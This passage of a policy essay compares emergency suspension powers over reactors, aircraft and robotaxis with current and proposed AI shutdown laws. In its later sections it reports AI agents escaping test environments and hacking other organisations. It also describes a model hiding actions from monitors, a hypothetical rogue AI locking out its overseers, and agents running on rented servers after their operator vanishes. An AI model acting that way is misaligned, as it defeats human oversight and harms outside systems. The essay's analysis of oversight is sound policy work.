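An immediate suspension also gives the licensee good reason to produce its evidence quickly, because it loses money every day it is suspended. In an ordinary lawsuit, the defendant keeps operating until the judge rules, so it gains from a slow case.

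The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can suspend a licence with immediate effect under section 2.202 of its rules. The section repeats the Act's two exceptions, wilfulness and public safety, and requires the order to give reasons. Anyone affected normally has 20 days to request a hearing.

The recipient can also challenge just the immediate effect, by arguing that the order does not rest on "adequate evidence". To pass this test, the NRC's staff need more than suspicion but much less than they would need to win the full case. The recipient has to start the challenge and offer evidence, but the staff bear the burden of persuasion, as the NRC explained in the Federal Register (2015). The order stays in force in the meantime. The NRC added this challenge to its rules in 1992, so it was not available to the utilities whose reactors the NRC shut down in 1979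 and 1987.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, individual aircraft, airlines and pilots. Ordinarily, a certificate holder may keep operating until the case is decided, according to a 1998 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. An emergency order ends that right at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, to review whether there is really an emergency. Under section 44709 of title 49 in the U.S. Code (2009), the board must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency it must put the order on hold. The board has 60 days to finish the full appeal, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the current text, *Title 49, §44709*. Aircraft manufacturers and airlines can use this procedure as well as pilots, according to the FAA's regulations in the eCFR.

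### Five reactors and a piping error

In October 1978 the operator of Beaver Valley, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, told the NRC that some of its pipes could come under more stress than its safety documents allowed. Engineers had been rechecking the pipes, partly because a manufacturer's drawings gave the wrong weight for some valves. The NRC followed up and found that the computer program used to design the plant calculated lower stresses in some places than a newer program did, according to *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979).

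The older program had mishandled plus and minus signs. An earthquake shakes the ground horizontally and vertically, and each motion can push the same piece of pipe sideways. The program calculated the two loads separately and added them with their signs, so a push to the left cancelled a push to the right. In a real earthquake both loads keep reversing and may well push the same way at the same moment. If the loads were 100 and −80 units, the program would give a total of 20. Adding their sizes gives 180, and the usual modern method, taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives about 128.

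NRC staff learned of the mistake on Thursday 8 March 1979. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the program for Beaver Valley and four other reactors: FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Beaver Valley's operator stopped its reactor on Friday without waiting for an order. NRC staff went to the firm's offices in Boston over the weekend, where early results for Beaver Valley showed that stress in several pipes exceeded the permitted limit.

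On Tuesday 13 March the NRC ordered all five reactors to be in cold shutdown within 48 hours, with the chain reaction stopped and the cooling water well below boiling point. Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, explained in the Surry orders that an earthquake might damage backup safety systems along with the systems they backed up. He also told the company that, to restart, it had to recalculate the stresses with a sound program and repair any piping that failed the test.

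The orders had less practical effect than they might seem to, because Beaver Valley had already stopped and Surry 2 was shut for repairs to its steam generators. NRC staff estimated that the reactors could restart between the end of April and early June. They called this the best case, since it assumed that there would be no hearings and no pipes would need repair.

### Peach Bottom and its sleeping operators

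On 24 March 1987 an NRC regional office received information that control-room operators at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, had been sleeping on duty. A week later the agency ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours; Unit 2 was already down for refuelling (NRC, *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the order took effect immediately and stated that managers knew or should have known about the operators' inattention.

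The NRC acted because it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), although nobody had found a fault in the reactor. A private plaintiff could hardly have obtained an injunction on that ground without showing that an accident was likely. The NRC did not have to estimate that likelihood, because competence was a condition of the operator's licence. A regulator that licensed AI developers could similarly suspend one whose staff kept ignoring alarms, even if nobody had yet shown that its model was dangerous.

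Proving that a company's habits have changed is harder than proving that a pipe is strong enough, and Peach Bottom stayed shut for two years. The company tried a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), and the affair led to a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. The commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart. By then the NRC had counted 33 operators who had slept or neglected their duties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

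### The DC-10 and the 737 MAX

The FAA has been slower to stop a whole type of aircraft than the NRC was to stop those reactors. On 25 May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. The FAA ordered inspections and let aircraft that passed them fly again. An association of airline passengers went to federal court in Washington, and on 5 June Judge Aubrey Robinson granted a temporary restraining order directing the FAA to ground the DC-10. By the next day inspectors had found more cracks in the structures that held the engines, and Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, suspended the aircraft's type certificate, the approval of its design. He restored it on 13 July.

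The passengers had sensibly sued the regulator rather than the airlines or the manufacturer, since the FAA could ground every American DC-10 with one order. People who want a dangerous AI model stopped might also find it easier to argue that an agency has neglected its duty than to prove that the model will cause a disaster. But a judge can only tell an agency to use a power it already has.

Bond also barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace. Foreign airlines challenged the ban, and in *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981) a federal appeals court held that he had exceeded his authority, because the United States had agreed to honour other countries' airworthiness certificates as long as those countries met international minimum standards. The ruling came long after the ban had ended, so Bond's order still applied to foreign operators flying to America throughout the emergency.

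In 2019 the FAA took longer than most of its foreign counterparts to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had found no basis for doing the same. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways.

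The FAA defended the delay by saying that it acted on data. That defence is reasonable for the first two days after the Ethiopian crash, when nobody could be sure that the two accidents had the same cause. The agency's decision after the first crash is harder to defend. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials let the plane keep flying because they expected a warning to pilots to contain the risk while Boeing rewrote the software. They may also have thought they had plenty of time, since the estimate covered several decades. The Ethiopian crash happened about three months later.

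The FAA lifted the grounding of the MAX on 18 November 2020. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The FAA always had the power to ground the plane, but it judged the danger partly on what Boeing told it.

### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). At about 9:30pm on 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, before stopping again.

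Cruise's staff met DMV officials and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage, and received it on 13 October.

Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole recording at meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that staff had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise may not have set out to hide the footage, but the DMV had good reason to object, because Cruise should have told it about the dragging rather than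 rely on a video link. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report about the crash with a federal regulator and agreed to pay $500,000.

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing with immediate effect, mainly because, it said, the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. CBS News reported that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. The company had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days of the request, and the suspension would continue in the meantime. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under the suspended permit.

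The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said there was "no set time for a suspension". Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, although California's order did not apply in other states. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. The company never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

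The DMV was already worried about the company in August 2023, when Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles and one collided with a fire engine. The department could then only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives this account to explain why the state wanted milder powers. A regulator that can only order a complete halt or ask for voluntary changes is likely to delay the halt until someone gets hurt.

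### California's rules in 2026

On 28 April 2026, California approved rules that let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, its operating hours, or the roads and weather in which its cars may drive, and require a person on board. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls these "targeted operational restrictions".

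As before, the DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but it can act at once on certain grounds, including misrepresentation. Under the old rule, set out in the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* (2024), it could also suspend a permit immediately if it decided that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation". The California DMV's new text replaces that ground with a finding that they pose "an imminent hazard". This sounds like a stricter test, and a company could argue that a danger that might take months to cause harm doesn't meet it. The DMV could still deal with such a danger on 30 days' notice.

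The deadlines for a hearing after an immediate order are the same as in Cruise's case. At the hearing, the company has to show why the suspension should not continue. A reactor operator challenging the immediate effect of an NRC order has a lighter burden, because the agency's staff have to justify the immediate effect.

The new rules also respond to the dispute over Cruise's video. Companies with commercial permits must now send the DMV their crash reports, and the department can demand camera footage. A company can lose its permit for answering misleadingly, answering late or not answering. But the specific requirement that cars save sensor data covers only the period before a collision, at least 30 seconds, and the most important footage in the Cruise case came afterwards. The DMV can ask for later footage, though a company might not have kept it.

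On 11 November 2026, the DMV used the new powers to bar driverless cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from every freeway in the state. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" but let the cars continue on ordinary streets. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another had appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) dated both incidents to the same week as the order.

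Waymo stressed that the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but the DMV didn't have to wait for either before acting. Waymo's cars had also entered construction zones in May, and the company had paused its freeway service, then resumed it in late July after updating its software. It must now give the DMV evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to the freeways, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

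Like Cruise, Waymo went further than the order required. It paused freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By 5 December there were no reports that the DMV had lifted the restriction. A partial stop is easier to order early because, if the order is a mistake, the company loses some of its trips rather than its whole business.

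### Costly stops on thin evidence

A regulator that can act before a hearing will sometimes stop something safe. Six days after the 1979 reactor orders, a member of the public wrote to the chairman of the NRC (1979) to protest at a burden of "some hundreds of millions of dollars". According to Devanney's later critical account, *without regard to economic and social*, the shutdown took 4.025 gigawatts offline. Any weakness in the pipes would matter only in a strong earthquake, which the eastern United States seldom has. The NRC's evidence about Surry was also indirect. It had seen overstressed pipes in the calculations for Beaver Valley and assumed that Surry, designed with the same program, might have them too.

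Representative John Dingell asked whether the NRC had considered alternatives to closing the plants. The NRC replied that none would have corrected the possible design fault or helped the plants withstand an earthquake. That is true, but the alternatives only needed to keep the risk acceptable for the few weeks the recalculation would take. A better argument for closing the plants was that one mistake might have weakened both the main safety systems and their backups, so the NRC could no longer assume that a backup would work if the main system failed.

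Airlines and pilots had complained for years that the FAA used its emergency power on weak evidence. Their best-known example was Bob Hoover, a famous air-show pilot. The FAA took away his medical certificate in 1993 after two inspectors questioned his fitness to fly, and he did not get it back until 1995. He could appeal, but he had no quick way to contest the claim that his case was an emergency. Congress created the 48-hour petition in 2000. Its supporters, including pilots' unions and the airlines' trade association, said it would bring "due process to certificate holders where now none exists", quoted in AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*.

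The five-day review works because the board decides only whether the danger is urgent enough to justify acting before the appeal, not whether the pilot is fit or the aircraft sound. If the danger isn't that urgent, the holder goes back to work and the FAA can still win the main case. A similar review of the June 2026 order against Anthropic would have been over within about a week. The company instead spent 18 days negotiating with the department that had issued the order, under a statute that rules out most lawsuits.

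A five-day review may be long enough to assess two inspectors' impressions of a pilot, but not to find the cause of a crash or test a large AI model. The reviewer would probably defer to the agency on technical questions. Big companies also have reasons not to challenge a regulator whose approval they will need again. Boeing publicly supported the grounding of the MAX on the day the FAA ordered it. So the right to a fast review protects small licensees most, and its main benefit may be that it makes officials write down their evidence before they act.

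### What the regulators had in place beforehand

| Case | From evidence to order | Length of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Five reactors, 1979 | 5 days after staff learned of the error; 138 days after the first report | About 7 to 12 weeks in the NRC's best case |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | 7 days after the report of sleeping operators | About 2 years |
| DC-10, 1979 | 11 days from the crash to the court's order; 12 to the FAA's | 37 days |
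| 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days after the second crash; 135 after the first | 20 months |
| Cruise, 2023 | 11 days after the DMV received the full video; 22 after the collision | Permanent in practice |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Days after the latest incidents; nearly 6 months after the first in May | Still in force on 5 December, as far as is known |

Regulators acted within days once they understood the problem, but understanding it sometimes took months. They could act quickly because legislators had required a licence years earlier. The NRC withdrew the reactor's permission to run, which made running it illegal, so it did not need to find a law that the piping error had broken. Most frontier AI models run without any licence that an official could suspend.

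Each licence also names **someone responsible**, so neither Denton nor the DMV had to investigate who controlled the machine. Denton addressed the Surry orders to a particular vice-president at the utility, and the DMV sent its order to Cruise's office on Bryant Street. Stone & Webster, which had made the piping error, was not the licensee. The NRC later noted that its procedures for most orders covered only licensees, and it has since widened them to include others, such as contractors. An AI regulator would need a similar power over cloud companies to stop a developer that refused to switch off its own model.

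**Inspectors and duties to report** supply the evidence. Beaver Valley's operator reported the high stresses itself, and NRC staff could check the calculations at the engineering firm's offices. California's DMV, by contrast, learned about robotaxis stuck in traffic only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly, until the 2026 rules made companies report them. Even a strict duty to report depends on the company's honesty, as Boeing and Cruise both showed, so a regulator also needs some way to check what it is told.

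The machine must also have **a safe state** to stop in. A reactor needs cooling after the chain reaction ends, which is one reason the NRC allowed 48 hours and specified cold shutdown. An airliner has to land first. Stopping a robotaxi safely is harder than it looks. The Cruise car injured the pedestrian further, or at least risked doing so, with a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer. Stopping in place can be dangerous too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher who rang the company to get cars moved was on hold for 53 minutes.

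A chatbot is easy to stop safely because the company can refuse new requests. An AI agent is harder to stop safely if it is halfway through changing a hospital's records or is running a factory. Somebody would have to decide in advance which tasks the agent should finish, which it should undo, and who would take over the rest. Without such a plan, officials may hesitate to order a stop in an emergency, much as the DMV hesitated over Cruise in August 2023.

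## Stop powers written for AI in Europe and the United States

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the European Union's AI Act to take dangerous general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, off the market. The EU does not license AI developers the way the United States licenses reactor operators. The United States has no equivalent power to remove AI models from the market. Its government relies on a voluntary scheme for checking new models, while Congress considers several bills.

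### The Commission's route to a recall

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. Under Article 88, national authorities can ask it to use that power.

The European Commission usually starts by requesting documents and information from a model's developer under *Article 91* in the Commission's edition of the Act. If the answers don't show whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU.

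A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, governs these evaluations. It covers how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to the law firm CMS, the draft let the Commission request source code, model weights and access to the hosting infrastructure.

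The stop power is in *Article 93*, which in the European Commission's edition allows the Commission to "request" that a developer comply with its basic duties, such as documenting the model, take steps to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the text sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which is much more drastic, and requires only that it, like every other measure, be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would surely argue that a withdrawal needs at least as much evidence as a milder measure.

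The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The Act does not add a daily penalty for continued refusal, so a company might be tempted to keep selling a model that earned it much more than the fine.

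The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation or deciding on a measure. Under *Article 94*, developers have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product surveillance, which normally gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Commission could therefore request a withdrawal within days if it already had the evidence, but gathering it through an evaluation would probably take much longer. Italy's order against DeepSeek, which took two days, did not require such an evaluation.

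### What national authorities can still stop

National authorities keep their power over AI systems, which are the products that companies build with models. For example, a hospital's triage software is an AI system, and the language model inside it may come from another company.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days for the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator fails to act, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market. Other member states and the Commission then usually have three months to object.

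This procedure has clearer deadlines than the Commission's, but it suits a faulty product better than a dangerous model. An authority could remove the triage software from its own country's hospitals while the same model kept running in hundreds of other products. When one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office also has the powers of a product authority.

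### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development until the model or system is on the market or in use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models still in research or prototyping before release. Legislators wanted to leave scientists free to experiment, and probably did not expect a test to harm outsiders.

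On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because of the exemption.

The exemption arguably covers the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal OpenAI evaluation of an unreleased model. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but that definition fits a planned trial much better than an accidental escape.

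The Commission has a better argument if the company was testing a model already on sale, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. It could also investigate how a developer handles its released models under Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. A company that repeatedly lost control of its test agents might have trouble showing that it met these requirements.

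Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest measure, having a model withdrawn from sale in Europe, would not stop OpenAI from running tests in California. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test. The Commission would have to use the threat of withdrawal or a fine to obtain commitments about containment.

### Voluntary vetting in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, asked AI companies to let the government test new models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*). Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. He wrote this on 8 June, four days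 before the Commerce Department shut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

The administration later produced a framework for reviewing frontier models but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether a participating company could also show its models to foreign governments.

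The order does not create a permit that an official could revoke, and as far as is known, neither does the framework. A company that leaves a voluntary scheme breaks no law, although Commerce might respond with another export-control letter. A licence would give the company more protection, because the government would have to give it written reasons and a hearing.

### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act expressly authorizes any official to halt a model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, in most cases within 15 days. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described this deadline before the bill became law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers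 to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 might still delay a release indirectly. It requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general could ask a judge to enforce that duty under the state's Unfair Competition Law. If a company had promised not to release models without certain safeguards, a judge might order it to keep that promise. A company with a vaguer framework would be less likely to face such an order.

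New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder law that relies on disclosure, incident reports within 72 hours, and fines. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress may override parts of both laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal rules, but the revised text had not been released by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

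### Three American proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

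| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Congress, by banning the systems in advance |
| What the government must show | A serious incident has already happened outside testing | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | The system is superintelligent or has a listed trait |
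| How fast | The order binds at once | When the judge rules | The ban needs no separate order |
| Who reviews it | The same secretary within five days, then the D.C. Circuit | Higher courts | Courts, if someone challenges the ban or its enforcement |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In a House committee | Under revision, with no report that anyone has introduced it | Introduced but not passed |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. His chances of getting a vote should improve in the new Congress, because Democrats will hold the House majority and elected him in November to their fourth-highest post there.

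The Sanders and Casar bill would ban a whole category of AI, which avoids disputes over whether a particular model is dangerous but makes the definitions even more important than in the other two. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. That month Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

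### What the Kill Switch Act would let officials stop

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems. After determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to respond in proportion to it, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn its users where it could. Officials would then check that it had complied.

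A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for that court and no expiry date for the order. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

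The bill defines a covered incident broadly. The definition includes unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, but it also includes a system hiding an action from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Chatbots pursue unintended goals fairly often, so a secretary could find a covered incident without much difficulty. But the incident must already have "occurred". The bill mentions "credible risk" only as a factor in deciding what shutdown tools companies should have, not as a reason to order companies to use them.

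As written, Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack or the problem with Fable 5, although Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), said it addresses both.

The main complaint about Fable 5 was that people could get past its safeguards, and nobody had reported a covered incident. The bill also applies only to a company that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 was three days old. Unless "technology" means a whole family of models, the bill would not cover any new model at first, whatever the model could do.

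The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But OpenAI was not earning money from the unreleased model, so the revenue test would still be a problem. The secretary might be able to fix that by changing the definitions of covered companies and technology by rule, but only Congress could change the testing exception.

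The reporting deadline is also too long for a fast-moving attack. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is several times as long as the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted.

### Anthropic's draft and the judge

In Anthropic's draft, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It must also threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic took these thresholds from Californian law. They are better suited to a rule about which risks a company must disclose than to an emergency power, because officials seldom know in advance how many people a danger will hurt.

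The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require considering the harm of leaving the model running.

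The draft would also bar other agencies and officials from suspending a model, and bar state courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. This could make some models harder to stop than they are now. In June, Anthropic had proposed a lower standard, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

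Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wanted courts to be able to act as quickly as they do over urgent dangers at work, and said the bar should not be so high that nobody could use the power. He also said the draft would leave export controls and other national-security powers in place, which seems to conflict with its reported ban on suspensions by anyone else. Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state law.

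Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, uses Cimino's comparison to argue against him. Under the workplace-safety law, the labour secretary can get a temporary restraining order without first telling the employer. Mowshowitz thinks AI needs the same sequence, with the model taken offline before the dispute is argued. He accepts that officials might abuse such a power, but notes that the government showed in June that it could already switch off a model by worse means.

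An AI law could also borrow a compromise from the workplace law, under which a restraining order issued without notice lasts no more than five days. It could let officials stop a model at once but require them to persuade a judge within a week. Officials could then not keep a model offline for months on their own authority, and the developer would lose a few days' revenue if the officials were wrong.

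### Misuse, political targeting and sabotage

Supporters of a statute want Congress to set the standard before an emergency arises. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Lieu and Moran for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Lieu's office complained that Commerce had "to awkwardly use an export law" in June.

Critics fear that officials will use any such power against companies they dislike. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, objected to hanging "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". They expect companies to delay useful models to avoid trouble. The digital-rights group EFF compared the June order to the government's old attempts to restrict encryption software, and called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse".

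These objections concerned the June order, and some of them are arguments for a better law. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the episode strengthened the case for Congress to legislate. The Kill Switch Act would give companies a clear route to court and require a report to Congress after each order. Anthropic had neither protection in June. But the Act would not require independent evidence, and its loose definition of an incident would give a hostile secretary wide discretion to issue orders.

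Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an independent agency that would review models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim before issuing a temporary order, then 30 days to give written reasons. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. Remedies would range from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to emergency restrictions for an acute threat.

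The obvious objection is that AI companies would capture the agency. Rasser answers that they already had too much influence in June, when Amazon's private complaint led to the shutdown. This shows that the existing process is bad, but the industry could also capture an agency that depends on it for expertise. Money is a more immediate problem, since the government's current testing centre has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024.

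Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have tested the model and would only be checking one new claim. That seems realistic for a jailbreak that officials can try themselves, but optimistic for an agent that has behaved strangely once and may not do so again.

Another fear is that the shutdown mechanism could itself cause a disaster. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses the Kill Switch Act as policy inspired by science fiction. An attacker who took control of the mechanism, or forged a convincing government order, could switch off a model that hospitals and power companies relied on.

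This is a serious engineering problem, but under the bill officials would send an order and the company would carry it out, much as Anthropic did in June. The government would not have a switch of its own. Companies that host their own models can already turn them off, so attackers could already target that mechanism. The bill also requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move essential services to a backup or an earlier model. It has little detail on how a company should verify that an order is genuine, so the detailed rules would need to settle that.

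A switch might also fail in an emergency. The *Examiner* describes a rogue AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out the people trying to stop it. A software command would be useless then. But the bill requires a "technical capability" and doesn't specify what kind, so the rules could require a way to cut the power or the network connection.

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado wants any evaluation of open-weight models to happen before publication, because nobody can recall the weights after people have downloaded them. She also argues that before officials restrict an American company's hosted model, they should have to show that its dangerous ability is not already available in open or foreign models. Otherwise users may move to a model that no American authority can patch or switch off.

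Her test would prevent pointless shutdowns, but officials should not apply it too strictly. Even if two models can both find a software flaw, only one may be able to do so cheaply across thousands of systems.

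## Anonymous operators and software without an owner: botnets, Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash

The EU's AI Act and the American bills are written for cases in which officials know which company to contact. People who run malicious software rarely identify themselves, but courts have issued orders against them for years. Most of that experience comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely without the owners' knowledge. The criminals send instructions through command-and-control servers. Anyone who takes over those servers, or the domain names that lead to them, can disable the network without catching any of the operators.

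An AI agent would pose a similar problem if it rented its own servers from several cloud companies, paid in cryptocurrency, and kept running after the person who started it had vanished. No court is known to have dealt with such an agent, so everything below about how the law would treat one is inferred from other cases.

### Suing someone without a name

In a John Doe proceeding, the plaintiff identifies the defendants by the things they use. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unknown people for selling illicit access to AI models. It described them by their websites, software tools and the stolen credentials they used, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The judge also allowed expedited discovery, so Microsoft could demand evidence before the defendants had responded.

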